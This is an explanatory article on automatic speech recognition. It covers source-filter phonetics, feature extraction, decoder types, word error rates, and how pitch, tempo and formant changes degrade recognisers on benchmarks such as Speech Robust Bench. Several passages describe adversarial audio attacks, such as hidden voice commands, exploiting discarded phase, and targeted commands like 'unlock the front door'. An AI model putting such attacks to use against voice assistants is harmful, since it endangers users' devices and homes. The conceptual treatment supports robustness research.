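# Speech recognition under changes of pitch, speed and voice, and its connection to adversarial audio

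## How speech recognisers turn sound into text

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is the conversion of recorded speech into text by software called a recogniser. Voice assistants, dictation programs, live captions and telephone menus depend on it. Recognisers make few mistakes on clear speech from an ordinary adult voice. They make more when the voice is unusually high, low, fast or slow, or computer-generated, often even when a human listener still understands every word.

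An attacker can also fool a recogniser with a sound that people take for noise but the recogniser transcribes as a command, or add a faint sound to a recording so that the transcript contains words nobody said. It is an open question whether these attacks and recognisers' everyday trouble with unusual voices have the same cause. Much of the answer depends on what a recogniser receives of a sound and what its first stages discard, which in turn depends on how a voice makes sound.

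### The voice as source and filter

When someone speaks a vowel, air from the lungs makes the vocal folds in the larynx vibrate. Listeners hear the rate of vibration, called the fundamental frequency, as pitch. The folds also produce tones at multiples of this frequency, called harmonics. *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of vocal folds vibrating 115 times a second (115 Hz), which also produce weaker harmonics at 230, 345, 460 Hz and so on.

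The buzz then passes through the vocal tract (the throat, mouth and nose). Like any cavity, the tract strengthens some frequencies and damps others, and the bands it strengthens are called formants. Moving the tongue and lips changes the shape of the tract and shifts the formants, so the same buzz can produce different vowels. In Jurafsky and Martin's typical spectra, the first two formants are at 268 and 2,416 Hz for the vowel of "tea", 903 and 1,695 Hz for "cat", and 295 and 817 Hz for "moo". The vowels of "tea" and "moo" have nearly the same first formant, so the second distinguishes them. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Do Computers Understand Human Speech*, puts the most useful range for perception at 0 to 4,000 Hz, with roughly one formant in each 1,000 Hz.

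Radio Rex, a toy of the 1920s, already worked on this principle. It was a celluloid dog on a spring, and sound energy at 500 Hz released the spring. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Automatic Speech Recognition* that this is about the first formant of the vowel in "Rex", so the dog seemed to come when called. Any other sound with enough energy at 500 Hz would also have released the spring.

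Phoneticians call this account the source-filter model. The vocal folds are the source and the vocal tract is the filter. The model treats them as independent, which is a good approximation. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois write the model as log|S(f)| = log|H(f)| + log|E(f)|, where S is the spectrum of the speech (how much energy it has at each frequency f), H is the effect of the filter and E is the spectrum of the source. The two contributions add on a logarithmic scale, which one of the processing steps below uses.

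In this model, pitch is determined by the source. Speed is how quickly the vocal tract moves from one shape to the next; an average word in conversation lasts about a quarter of a second. Timbre is whatever makes two voices sound different at the same pitch and loudness. It depends largely on the shape of the spectrum, and therefore mostly on the filter.

Formants therefore distinguish vowels and also vary between speakers, because a shorter vocal tract has higher formants. The average tract measures about 16.9 cm in men and 14.1 cm in women. Jurafsky and Martin measured the vowel of "she" in a telephone recording of a young woman and found formants at 540 and 2,581 Hz, compared with 268 and 2,416 Hz in their typical spectrum for the same vowel. The first formant was twice as high in her recording, so neither a person nor a machine can identify a vowel from absolute frequencies alone.

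The effect of changing a voice depends on which part of it changes. In English, a higher fundamental frequency can turn a statement into a question, but it rarely turns one word into another. Raising the formants alters the cues that distinguish vowels. Whether software that raises a recording's pitch also raises its formants depends on the algorithm.

### One second of audio, step by step

Most recognisers first convert the sound wave into a more compact description, and nearly every step of the conversion loses some information.

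The first step is sampling, in which a converter measures the signal from the microphone at regular intervals, typically 16,000 times a second, and rounds each measurement to a whole number, usually one of 65,536 levels. Capturing a wave takes at least two measurements per cycle, one for the crest and one for the trough, so 16,000 samples a second can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 Hz. Most of the information in speech lies below 10,000 Hz, so the loss is small and mainly affects hissing consonants such as "s". Telephone networks lose much more because they remove frequencies above 4,000 Hz.

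Next the software cuts the second into overlapping frames, usually 25 milliseconds long, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. Each frame holds 400 samples, and the second yields about a hundred frames. The vocal tract hardly moves during a frame, so the software can treat the sound as steady. It fades each frame at the edges because an abrupt cut would introduce frequencies that were never in the speech. Because the frames overlap, framing itself loses little information, but the later steps describe each frame as a whole, so rapid events inside it begin to blur.

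A Fourier transform then splits each frame into its component frequencies. A frame of 400 samples gives 201 frequencies, spaced 40 Hz apart. For each one, two numbers, a and b, together encode the component's strength and its phase (where in its cycle it starts). The reverse transform recovers the samples exactly.

The serious loss comes when the software keeps only the magnitude, √(a² + b²), and drops the phase. The pairs (3, 4) and (5, 0), for example, both have a magnitude of 5. Waveforms that look and sound quite different can therefore share one magnitude spectrum, and attackers have used this to disguise commands as noise. The Fourier transform itself is reversible, and different sounds become identical when only the magnitude is kept. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, describe the transform itself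 as many-to-one, but the effect is the same for a recogniser that uses only magnitudes.

The software next applies mel filters, which add up the energy in overlapping frequency bands spaced evenly on the mel scale. This scale spaces frequencies roughly as the ear does, by the formula mel(f) = 1127 ln(1 + f/700). A step from 300 to 400 Hz covers 107 mels, while a step from 7,000 to 7,100 Hz covers only about 15. The original Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, has 80 bands, and the version that Jurafsky and Martin describe has 128. By the formula, half of the bands lie below about 1,770 Hz. Adding up the energy removes detail within each band, and the bands widen with frequency. With 80 filters, neighbouring bands near 7,000 Hz are about 240 Hz apart, too far to show separate harmonics of most voices. Near the bottom of the range, the bands are narrow enough that harmonics can still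 show, particularly in a high voice.

Then the software takes the logarithm of each band's energy. This step compresses differences between loud sounds and, like the Fourier transform, is reversible. It also makes the description less sensitive to distance from the microphone, because a change of volume now adds the same amount to every band. The result is a mel-spectrogram, a picture of energy over time and frequency. It describes one second of sound with 8,000 numbers (100 frames of 80) instead of the original 16,000.

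Many recognisers stop there, but older ones usually add a cosine transform, which produces mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). The transform treats the row of logarithms as a wave and separates its slow variations from its fast ones. Formants appear in this wave as broad humps and harmonics as fine ripples. Source and filter add together on a logarithmic scale, so keeping only the slow components keeps mostly the filter and discards mainly pitch. Systems typically keep the first 12 coefficients and one value for energy, then append how these change from frame to frame, for a total of 39 numbers. The separation is not quite as clean as Jurafsky and Martin say. In a high voice, the harmonics are far apart and trace the humps poorly, so pitch still affects the coefficients.

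Some models skip these steps and take the raw waveform as input. HuBERT, a model that learns mostly from speech without transcripts, passes the 16,000 samples in each second of audio through seven layers of small learned filters, which shorten the sequence 320-fold to 50 vectors a second. Training determines what such a network keeps, including whether it keeps phase. HuBERT still relies on the traditional pipeline in its first stage of training, when it learns to predict which of 100 groups a hidden stretch of sound belongs to, because the researchers formed those groups from MFCCs.

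### Four kinds of model

After these steps, a neural network called an encoder turns the frames into vectors that also take account of neighbouring sound. The recogniser must then convert this long sequence of vectors into a shorter sequence of letters. A word of five letters may span 25 frames, and the training data rarely mark which frame goes with which letter. The main types of recogniser differ in how they do this conversion.

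In connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the network outputs one symbol for every frame, either a letter or a blank. A fixed rule then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. The sequence d-i-i-n-n-blank-n-e-e-r becomes "dinner"; without the blank it would become "diner". Many frame sequences reduce to the same text, and training raises their total probability, P(Y|X) = Σ Π p(aₜ|X), where X is the audio, Y the text, aₜ the symbol at frame t, and the sum runs over every sequence that reduces to Y. Each symbol's probability in the product depends on the audio but not on the other symbols. CTC can therefore compute all frames at once, which makes it fast, but it doesn't learn a language model (a model of which words tend to follow which). Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, note that CTC often needs a separate language model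 to be competitive.

The transducer also moves through the audio frame by frame, but it has a second network that acts as a small built-in language model, taking the letters written so far as input. A third network combines the outputs of the first two to produce either a letter or a blank. If it produces a letter, the system writes it and stays at the same frame. If it produces a blank, the system moves to the next frame. A transducer doesn't need to wait for the end of a sentence, and it has become a dominant design for live recognition, according to Tabrej and colleagues.

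Encoder-decoder models process a whole stretch of sound before writing anything. Whisper, introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), takes 30 seconds at a time. Its decoder then writes the text Y piece by piece, and the probability of each piece depends on the audio X and all the text before it: P(Y|X) = Π p(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁, X). At each step, a mechanism called attention gives more weight to the parts of the audio that are relevant to the next piece. Radford and colleagues describe the decoder as an audio-conditional language model. This helps with unclear words, because the surrounding sentence narrows the choice, but it also means the decoder can write likely text that the audio barely supports. During development, Whisper often inserted plausible but almost always wrong speaker names, because many of the internet transcripts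 in its training data included speaker names. A short round of further training on transcripts without them fixed the problem.

In an audio-language model, the decoder is a large language model that learned from text before it received any audio. *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, Mistral's technical account from December 2026, describes one such model. An audio encoder feeds an adapter, a small network that reduces the sound to 12.5 vectors a second in a form the language model can use. The developers train all three parts together. Starting from a larger text model improved transcription of the names of medicines, places and well-known people, so knowledge from text feeds into the transcript. Mistral built this model for transcription, but general-purpose audio-language models such as Google's Gemini can also answer a spoken question or act on a spoken instruction. In those models, altered sound may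 change what the system does as well as what it writes.

### Counting errors

The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). To compute it, a program aligns the recogniser's text with a correct transcript and counts substituted, deleted and inserted words:

WER = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words actually spoken

Suppose someone says "turn on the kitchen light" and the recogniser returns "turn on a chicken light now". It has replaced "the" with "a" and "kitchen" with "chicken", and inserted "now". Three errors over the five words spoken give a word error rate of 60%. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors. If the recogniser returns ten wrong words for a two-word command, the rate is 500%.

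WER gives every word the same weight, so mistaking "the" for "a" counts as much as mistaking "kitchen" for "chicken", though only the second changes the meaning of a command. Differences in spelling and formatting also count as errors unless the evaluator standardises both texts first. When Radford and colleagues did this, WER fell by up to 50 percent on several datasets, usually because of a quirk such as the way the reference transcripts split contractions.

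*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests all the open models it compares under the same rules and on the same kind of hardware. As of March 2026 it listed 86 systems. These five show the spread of results on short English recordings, averaged over eight test sets.

| Model | Type | WER (%) | Seconds of audio per second of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | Encoder-decoder | 5.42 | 525 |
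| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | Language-model decoder | 5.63 | 418 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | Transducer | 6.05 | 3,390 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | CTC | 7.40 | 2,730 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | Encoder-decoder | 7.44 | 146 |

The most accurate systems use decoders that model language, while CTC and transducer systems are several times faster. Accuracy does not depend only on the type of decoder, though. Whisper has the same basic design as the most accurate model but is slightly less accurate than the CTC model.

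A WER means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. Whisper Large v3 scores 7.44% here and 4.2% on the benchmark of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro came second on that benchmark with 2.9%, although Google had not trained it specifically for transcription. The kind of speech makes an even larger difference. Jurafsky and Martin list rough figures for good systems of 2023 and 2024: 1.4% on clean audiobooks, 11% on meetings, 16.2% on interviews with African American speakers and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. To measure how much a change of pitch or speed raises the WER, a researcher has to run the same recogniser on the same recordings with and without the change.

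### Terms for attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model makes a mistake but a person notices no relevant change. In audio, it is typically a normal-sounding recording that the recogniser transcribes wrongly. A hidden voice command, by contrast, is a sound that the recogniser transcribes as a command but a person cannot understand.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the transcript is wrong in any way, for example if "turn on the kitchen light" becomes "turn on a chicken light now". A targeted attack has to produce a text that the attacker chose beforehand, such as "unlock the front door". This is much harder, because nearly every possible error produces some other text. An untargeted attack is therefore scored as successful when the WER against the spoken words is high, and a targeted one when the WER against the attacker's text is low,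 ideally zero.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the complete model, including its learned numerical weights, and can calculate how a tiny change to any sample would shift the output. A black-box attacker has only the model's outputs, or general knowledge of how such systems work. Abdullah and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who knows nothing about the model's type, layers or weights but is familiar with audio processing. This familiarity is very useful because so many recognisers share the same first steps.

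An attacker can feed audio to the recogniser as a file, which preserves every sample, or play it over the air, through a loudspeaker to a microphone. Playing it over the air adds echoes, background noise and distortion from the equipment, any of which can spoil a carefully computed signal.

Researchers commonly report the strength of an added sound as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels. The speech is the signal and the added sound is the noise, so SNR = 20 log₁₀(speech amplitude / added amplitude). At 0 decibels the two are equally strong. At 20 decibels the added sound has a tenth of the speech's amplitude, and at 40 decibels a hundredth. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so at 40 decibels the added sound has one ten-thousandth of the speech's power.

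Listeners may notice noise even when the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is high, because the ratio is normally an average over the whole recording and the ear is more sensitive to some frequencies than to others. A loud vowel may hide a faint hiss that is easy to hear in the pause after it.

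## What changing pitch, speed or timbre does to the input

"Pitch shift" and "speed change" can each mean several operations, which affect the sound differently. *Analyzing Robustness of End-to-End Neural Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Rajendran and Zou, 2022) uses "speed" for a change that also moves the pitch, and reports more errors both when speech is sped up and when it is slowed down. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024), a collection of tests with altered recordings, distinguishes this kind of speed change from a tempo change, which leaves the pitch alone, and from a pitch change, which leaves the duration alone.

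The example input is one second of a 120 Hz voice holding a vowel with formants at 700 and 1,200 Hz. An octave is twelve semitones and doubles the frequency, so raising the voice by four semitones multiplies its pitch by 2^(4/12), or about 1.26. The table shows five operations that use this factor.

| Operation | Duration | Pitch | Formants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling to a higher speed | 0.79 s | 151 Hz | 882 and 1,512 Hz |
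| Time stretching | 1.26 s | 120 Hz | 700 and 1,200 Hz |
| Pitch shift by stretching, then resampling | 1 s | 151 Hz | 882 and 1,512 Hz |
| Formant-preserving pitch shift | 1 s | 151 Hz | 700 and 1,200 Hz |
| Formant shift alone | 1 s | 120 Hz | 882 and 1,512 Hz |

The last row is a change of timbre only. The speaker seems to hold the same note with a shorter vocal tract.

### Resampling

Resampling has the same effect as running a tape too fast or too slow. The software calculates new samples from the old ones, and the recogniser reads them at the usual 16,000 a second. If the original wave is s(t), the new one is s(αt), where α is the speed factor. This multiplies every frequency in the recording by α, including those of the harmonics and formant peaks.

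Multiplying every frequency by α adds log α to its position on a logarithmic axis, so the whole spectrum shifts without changing shape. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) used this property in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* to build a detector of computer-generated music that still works after a speed change. Their formulas wrongly show the frequencies of s(αt) falling as α rises, but the property holds whether the spectrum shifts up or down.

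Resampling leaves few artefacts, and most of them are at the top of the frequency range. Speeding a recording up by a factor of 1.26 pushes everything above about 6,350 Hz, including part of the hiss of "s", past the recogniser's limit of 8,000 Hz. A good resampler filters out this energy, which would otherwise fold back into lower frequencies as false tones. Slowing a recording to half speed moves its highest frequencies down to 4,000 Hz and leaves about 20 of 80 mel bands almost empty, much as on a telephone line.

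A resampled voice also differs from a person who really talks fast, because nobody's vocal tract gets shorter when they hurry.

### Time stretching

Overlap-add lengthens a recording without slowing its vibrations, which would lower the pitch. It cuts the speech into short overlapping frames and lays them down again at a wider spacing. To stretch a recording by a factor of 1.26, it might take a frame every 10 milliseconds and lay one down every 12.6. The waveform inside each frame stays the same, so the pitch and formants there do too.

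A 120 Hz voice repeats every 8.3 milliseconds, and each frame now starts 2.6 milliseconds, or about a third of a cycle, too late to line up with the one before. The crests no longer line up where the frames overlap, so some harmonics partly cancel. *Epoch-Synchronous Overlap-Add (ESOLA) for Time- and Pitch-Scale Modification of Speech Signals* (2018) gives the resulting inconsistent pitch as the main disadvantage of plain overlap-add. Synchronised versions fix most of this by sliding each frame slightly until its waveform matches the previous one.

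These versions work well on a single voice and for small changes. Laroche and Dolson (1999) put the limit at changes of about 20 to 30 percent in *Improved Phase Vocoder Time-Scale Modification of Audio*. Beyond that, the sound may warble, its tempo may become uneven, and abrupt sounds may double or disappear. For example, if two neighbouring frames both contain the burst of air in a "t", stretching the recording moves the two copies apart, and a listener may hear the burst twice. Shortening the recording may remove the burst altogether.

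The phase vocoder works on the Fourier transform of each frame instead. It keeps the magnitude of each component and recalculates the phase so that the component continues smoothly at the new frame spacing. This requires the component's exact frequency, which the vocoder works out from how far the phase has advanced since the previous frame.

*Variable-Rate Harmonic-Percussive Time-Scale Modification with Real-Time Playback in Python* (Lubis, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses frames of 2,048 samples at 22,050 samples a second, so its frequency channels are 10.8 Hz apart. The channel nearest to a 120 Hz tone is at 118.4 Hz. A tone at exactly 118.4 Hz would advance by 1.184 cycles in 10 milliseconds, but the measured phase fits an advance of 1.200. The extra 0.016 cycles in 10 milliseconds amount to 1.6 Hz, so the true frequency is 120 Hz. If the software places the next frame 12.6 milliseconds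 later, it has to advance the phase by 120 × 0.0126 = 1.512 cycles.

This keeps each channel consistent over time, but the channels lose their alignment with one another. Lubis and colleagues note that this makes abrupt sounds fuzzy. A "t" is sharp because many frequencies peak at the same instant, and when their phases drift apart, the energy spreads out over the frame. In Lubis and colleagues' system, a frame lasts 93 milliseconds, longer than many consonants. Laroche and Dolson say the same loss of alignment also makes the voice sound hollow, as if the speaker had moved much further from the microphone.

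Phase errors can affect recognisers even though most of them discard phase, because overlapping frames with mismatched phases partly cancel, which changes the magnitudes. When Laroche and Dolson stretched a gliding tone of constant strength to twice its length, the strength of the result rose and fell. Better starting phases nearly removed these fluctuations in this simple case. Speech is harder because its pitch glides constantly and sounds keep starting and stopping, so a mel-spectrogram of stretched speech can contain fluctuations that the speaker didn't produce.

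Some software combines the two methods. Lubis and colleagues first separate a recording into steady and abrupt sounds, then use the phase vocoder on the steady part and overlap-add on the abrupt part, with frames of only 12 milliseconds to keep the starts of sounds sharp. They designed and tested their system for music.

### Pitch shifting with and without the formants

The common way to shift pitch is to stretch the recording and then resample it. Stretching by 1.26 turns one second into 1.26 seconds at the old pitch. Resampling by 1.26 brings it back to one second and raises the pitch to 151 Hz, but also raises the formants. The result contains artefacts from the stretching and lacks the high frequencies lost in resampling.

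Shah and colleagues changed pitch with a function from torchaudio, a widely used audio library, that works this way, so their "pitch" tests also move the formants. The largest upward shift, a full octave, would put the example vowel's formants at 1,400 and 2,400 Hz. They also rated the altered recordings with an automatic estimate of sound quality, where higher scores are worse. Lowering the pitch by an octave scored 80.8, raising it by an octave scored 45.9, and stretching speech to twice its length without changing the pitch scored 35.1.

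Keeping the formants in place requires separating the source from the filter. Pitch-synchronous overlap-add (PSOLA) does this without calculating a spectrum. As *Techniques and Challenges in Speech Synthesis* (2017) explains, it cuts the speech into pieces, each centred on one pulse of the vocal folds, and moves them closer together to raise the pitch or further apart to lower it. Each piece contains the vocal tract's response to one pulse, so the formants barely change. For the example voice, the spacing shrinks from 8.3 to 6.6 milliseconds. One second of the original speech has 120 pieces and one second of the new speech needs 151, so the software uses 31 pieces twice.

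PSOLA has no good way to handle voiceless sounds such as "s" and "f", because they have no pulses to centre on. Repeating pieces of their noise at regular intervals can add a faint buzz. PSOLA also has to find the pulses correctly, which is difficult in a creaky or noisy voice.

Another approach separates the broad humps of the spectrum from its fine ripples. Ellinas, Vioni and colleagues (2025) do this to the mel-spectrogram itself in *Pseudo-Cepstrum*. They reconstruct an approximate full spectrum from the mel bands, then use a cosine transform, as in MFCCs, to separate the humps from the ripples. They rescale only the ripples and convert everything back into a mel-spectrogram, from which a neural network produces sound.

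They tested shifts of up to an octave in both directions on ten sentences, and ten listeners rated each recording. Near the original pitch, all the neural networks scored above 4 out of 5 for naturalness. Scores fell gradually as the shift grew, and the best of the networks stayed about level with PSOLA. Ellinas and colleagues consider shifts of up to six semitones in either direction safer.

Text-to-speech voices can have the same problem. *FastPitchFormant* (2021) compares two speech synthesisers at several pitch settings. The ordinary one distorted the shape of the spectrum as the pitch changed. The other, which models source and filter separately, kept the shape nearly the same, and its pronunciation was more consistent. Raising the pitch of a synthetic voice may therefore alter its vowels even without resampling.

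### The raised vowel on the mel scale

Converting the frequencies to mels shows where the raised vowel ends up in the recogniser's input.

| | Original | Raised, formants moved | Raised, formants kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 120 Hz, 178 mels | 151 Hz, 220 mels | 151 Hz, 220 mels |
| First formant | 700 Hz, 781 mels | 882 Hz, 919 mels | 700 Hz, 781 mels |
| Second formant | 1,200 Hz, 1,125 mels | 1,512 Hz, 1,297 mels | 1,200 Hz, 1,125 mels |

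With 80 bands up to 8,000 Hz, neighbouring bands are about 35 mels apart. The shift raises the first formant by 138 mels, or about four bands, and the second by 171 mels, or about five. This puts the first formant close to the 903 Hz typical of the vowel in "cat", but the second is still well below that vowel's 1,695 Hz. On a purely logarithmic axis, both formants would have moved equally far. The mel scale is closer to linear at low frequencies, so the lower formant moves less, and sliding the whole spectrogram up or down cannot undo the change.

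The combination of pitch and formants is also unusual. If the original speaker had an average man's vocal tract of 16.9 cm, the raised formants would suit a tract of 13.4 cm, shorter than the average woman's. But the raised pitch is only 151 Hz, while women's voices average roughly 200 Hz. Stretching and resampling multiplies pitch and formants by the same factor, whereas men and women differ much more in pitch than in formants. A recogniser may have had little training on such voices. Some systems rescale the frequency axis for each speaker to compensate for differences in tract length.

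When the formants stay in place, the input changes much less. The harmonics are 151 Hz apart instead of 120, so they fall at different points on the same humps. The harmonic nearest the first formant is at 756 Hz instead of 720, a difference of less than the width of one mel band.

The filters leave some pitch information in the mel-spectrogram. Separate harmonics remain visible up to roughly 1,200 Hz in the original voice and about 1,700 Hz in the raised one. The method of Ellinas and colleagues shifts the pitch in a mel-spectrogram, so it could not work if none remained. They also cite a speech synthesiser that took its pitch from an 80-band mel-spectrogram instead of using the separate pitch value its designers had supplied. The recogniser has to learn in training to disregard the remaining pitch, but it can't learn to disregard formants because it needs them to tell vowels apart.

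### A consonant at double speed

Changing the duration affects other parts of the model. A 60-millisecond consonant spans six of the usual 10-millisecond steps between frames. At double speed, it lasts 30 milliseconds and spans three. Each frame is 25 milliseconds long, so three or four fit entirely inside the original consonant, but at most one fits inside the faster version. The other frames that overlap the consonant also include parts of the sounds around it.

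The model then shortens the sequence further. HuBERT produces one vector every 20 milliseconds, so the consonant spans three vectors at normal speed and one and a half at double speed. Mistral's Voxtral model produces one every 80 milliseconds, so the consonant spans three-quarters of a vector at normal speed and three-eighths at double speed. A vector contains many numbers and can describe several sounds at once, so the consonant isn't necessarily lost. But at double speed, each vector has to represent twice as much speech as the model learned to fit into it.

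These numbers are the same whether software resampled the speech or only shortened it. Resampling to double speed also doubles the formant frequencies, so the model must recognize sounds that are higher in frequency as well as shorter.

Convolutional layers are sensitive to changes in duration because each of the small learned filters they slide along the input spans a fixed number of frames. For example, a filter that responds to a silence of five frames followed by a burst fits poorly when the silence lasts two or three.

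Jacques, Tiganj and colleagues (2021), in *A deep convolutional neural network that is invariant to time rescaling*, used Morse code to demonstrate the problem. They trained an ordinary convolutional network on 43 symbols at a single speed until it recognised all of them, but even a small change of speed then reduced its accuracy to chance. They also built a network whose memory is spaced logarithmically in time, so that a change of speed becomes a shift, as it does on a logarithmic frequency axis. This network remained almost perfect when the code was up to about ten times slower. It did less well when the code was faster, though still better than chance. The ordinary network also failed to generalise to new speeds in an experiment with spoken digits.

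A speech recogniser should lose accuracy much more gradually than the Morse network, because it trains on many people who speak at different rates. But an ordinary convolution does not extend that tolerance to rates well outside the training data.

Fast speech can leave a CTC decoder with too few vectors, because it outputs at most one letter per vector. To spell "dinner" it needs at least seven vectors, six for the letters and one for the blank between the two n's. If the word lasts a quarter of a second, a model with 50 vectors a second has about twelve. At double speed it has about six, so it can't spell the word correctly, however it is trained. Models that output longer pieces of words need fewer vectors. CTC handles slow speech better, because it merges the repeated letters that the extra vectors produce.

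A transducer doesn't have this limit, since it can output several letters per frame. An encoder-decoder model can also output text of any length up to a set maximum, but it has learned how much text usually goes with a stretch of audio. At a quarter of a second per word, Whisper's 30-second window holds about 120 words, and at double speed about 240. A decoder trained mostly on speech at the slower rate may skip words at double speed. With very slow speech, it may repeat words or fill the gaps with likely text.

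### Pitch in tone languages

A recogniser of English can ignore most of the pitch, but in a tone language pitch distinguishes words. The Mandarin syllable "ma" means "mother" with a high, level pitch, "hemp" with a rising one, "horse" with a low or dipping one and "scold" with a falling one. All four have the same consonant and vowel, so the formants hardly distinguish them. The recogniser has to rely on the blurred pitch in the mel-spectrogram, on cues such as length and loudness, and on the surrounding words.

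A uniform pitch shift moves these tones up or down but keeps their shape. For example, a shift of four semitones turns a rise from 110 to 140 Hz into a rise from 139 to 176 Hz, which is the same ratio. The shift is more likely to cause confusion in languages such as Cantonese, which have several level tones that differ mainly in height and may be only a few semitones apart. An upward shift can put a lower tone where a higher one used to be. A person or a model can still judge the tone against the speaker's other words, which have shifted too, but a one-word command provides no such comparison.

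Changing how the pitch moves does more damage. Flattening a voice to a monotone, as some robotic voice effects do, removes the difference between rising and falling pitch. Doubling the speed leaves half as many frames in which to detect that difference.

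## How much accuracy is lost on shifted and stretched speech

Experiments that test the same recogniser on original and altered recordings consistently find that it loses accuracy on shifted and stretched speech. The size of the loss varies between experiments, and the results may not carry over well to people whose voices are naturally high, low, fast or slow.

### Speech Robust Bench

The broadest set of such tests is Speech Robust Bench, which Shah and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They altered standard test recordings, including 5.4 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks read by 40 people. Each effect has four levels of severity. Pitch moves up or down by a quarter, a half, three-quarters or a full octave. Tempo and speed rise to 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 or 2 times the original, or fall to 0.875, 0.75, 0.625 or 0.5 times. The benchmark also covers noise, echoes,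 synthetic speech and adversarial attacks.

Shah and colleagues group the pitch, tempo and speed changes with five other effects, such as boosted bass and tremolo (a rapid wobble in loudness), and give each recogniser one score for the group, where lower is better. Whisper large-v2 scored 2.8, NVIDIA's Canary scored 15.0, and wav2vec 2.0 large, an older Meta model that takes the raw waveform as input, scored 24.1. The order is the same on LibriSpeech alone, where they scored 1.6, 12.7 and 15.8.

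The models rank differently on the unaltered LibriSpeech recordings, where Canary had a WER of 1.7%, wav2vec 2.0 large 3.0% and Whisper 3.9%. Canary made less than half as many errors as Whisper on these recordings, but its score for the effects was about eight times worse.

Model size made a large difference. OpenAI trained the multilingual versions of Whisper on the same 680,000 hours of audio, and their scores for the effects on LibriSpeech improve with the number of learned weights. The smallest version (39 million weights) scored 26.1, the next three scored 14.8, 4.5 and 2.1, and the largest (1.55 billion) scored 1.6. The smallest Whisper did worse than wav2vec 2.0 large, although OpenAI had trained it on far more speech.

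The type of decoder may matter too. NVIDIA's Parakeet comes in transducer and CTC versions. At 1.1 billion weights the transducer scored 3.7 and the CTC model 6.4, and at 0.6 billion they scored 6.0 and 7.3. The CTC model did worse at both sizes, as expected, because a CTC decoder can run out of vectors when speech is very fast and so should cope less well with it. But the scores also cover bass and tremolo, so they can't confirm that this is the reason.

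An earlier version of the benchmark includes some results for single effects. Whisper large-v2 did best on most alterations, but the large version of HuBERT beat it on speech with a slowed tempo, even though HuBERT was trained on less than a tenth as much audio. A version of wav2vec 2.0 with extra training on its own transcripts also beat Whisper on this speech.

### The correction for sound quality

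Shah and colleagues calculate the group scores by dividing the rise in word error rate (WER) by an estimate of how much the alteration damaged the sound. This is reasonable, because a recogniser that fails on a slight change should get a worse score than one that fails only when the recording is nearly ruined.

The estimate averages two automatic measures. DNSMOS is a neural network that predicts how listeners would rate the altered recording, without using the original. PESQ, a measure from telephone engineering, compares the altered recording with the original. Both are reported here on the benchmark's scale, where higher scores mean worse quality.

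| Alteration | DNSMOS | PESQ |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch up a quarter octave | 32.2 | 85.7 |
| Pitch up a full octave | 45.9 | 86.3 |
| Tempo 1.25 times | 24.3 | 78.9 |
| Tempo 2 times | 58.3 | 82.3 |
| White noise, 30 dB below the speech | 70.3 | 42.2 |
| White noise as strong as the speech | 117.3 | 86.1 |

PESQ works well for noise, where the score doubles as the noise gets stronger, but it barely varies with the size of a pitch shift. The comparison only makes sense when the original and altered recordings line up, and any shift from three semitones to twelve puts the harmonics in the wrong places. A three-semitone shift therefore gets about the same PESQ score as adding white noise as strong as the speech.

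Dividing by such a high number distorts the results in two ways. It makes the losses on pitch-shifted speech look small next to the losses on mild noise, and it nearly cancels the intended extra penalty for failing on small shifts. The combined estimate for an upward shift is 58.0 at a quarter octave and 65.1 at a full octave, so an error on the mildest shift counts only 12 percent more than an error on the most extreme one. For downward shifts, the estimate is lower at three-quarters of an octave (53.4) than at a quarter (60.9), because PESQ drops to 55.5 at the three-quarter setting alone, for no obvious reason.

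None of this changes how recognisers rank on any single effect, because every recogniser's result is divided by the same number. But the scores are a poor measure of how quickly accuracy falls as a shift grows.

### Small shifts and large shifts

Katkov, Liotta and Vietti (2024) examined that question in *ASR Systems Under Acoustic Challenges* and reported plain word error rates. They tested three sizes of Whisper, a small convolutional model called QuartzNet, and three versions of the Conformer, whose encoder combines convolution with attention. They used about 13,000 recordings each in English, Italian and German from Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud.

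Time stretching raised the error rate of every model. Accuracy fell noticeably even at stretch factors of 0.9 and 1.1, where people still understand everything. In all three languages, Whisper large-v3 handled slowed speech better and the Conformer transducer handled sped-up speech better.

Pitch shifts also lowered every model's accuracy, though the Conformer transducer lost the least. Surprisingly, most of the loss appeared at the smallest shift, and larger shifts added little.

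In a later journal study, *Speech recognition in adverse conditions*, Katkov, Liotta and Vietti (2026) used a newer release of Common Voice, added recorded noise from offices, cafés and traffic, and calculated confidence intervals. Larger models were generally more robust but still lost accuracy when the timing or the spectrum changed. The models were more stable in Italian and German than in English, which the researchers tentatively attributed to more regular spelling.

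The 2024 figures cast some doubt on this. On unaltered recordings, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 11% in English and 6% in both German and Italian, as the spelling explanation would predict. But Whisper base, a much smaller model, had 26% in English, 30% in German and 37% in Italian, although regular spelling should have helped it too. The Conformer models had another advantage, since their developers had trained them on other recordings from Common Voice, the same source as the test.

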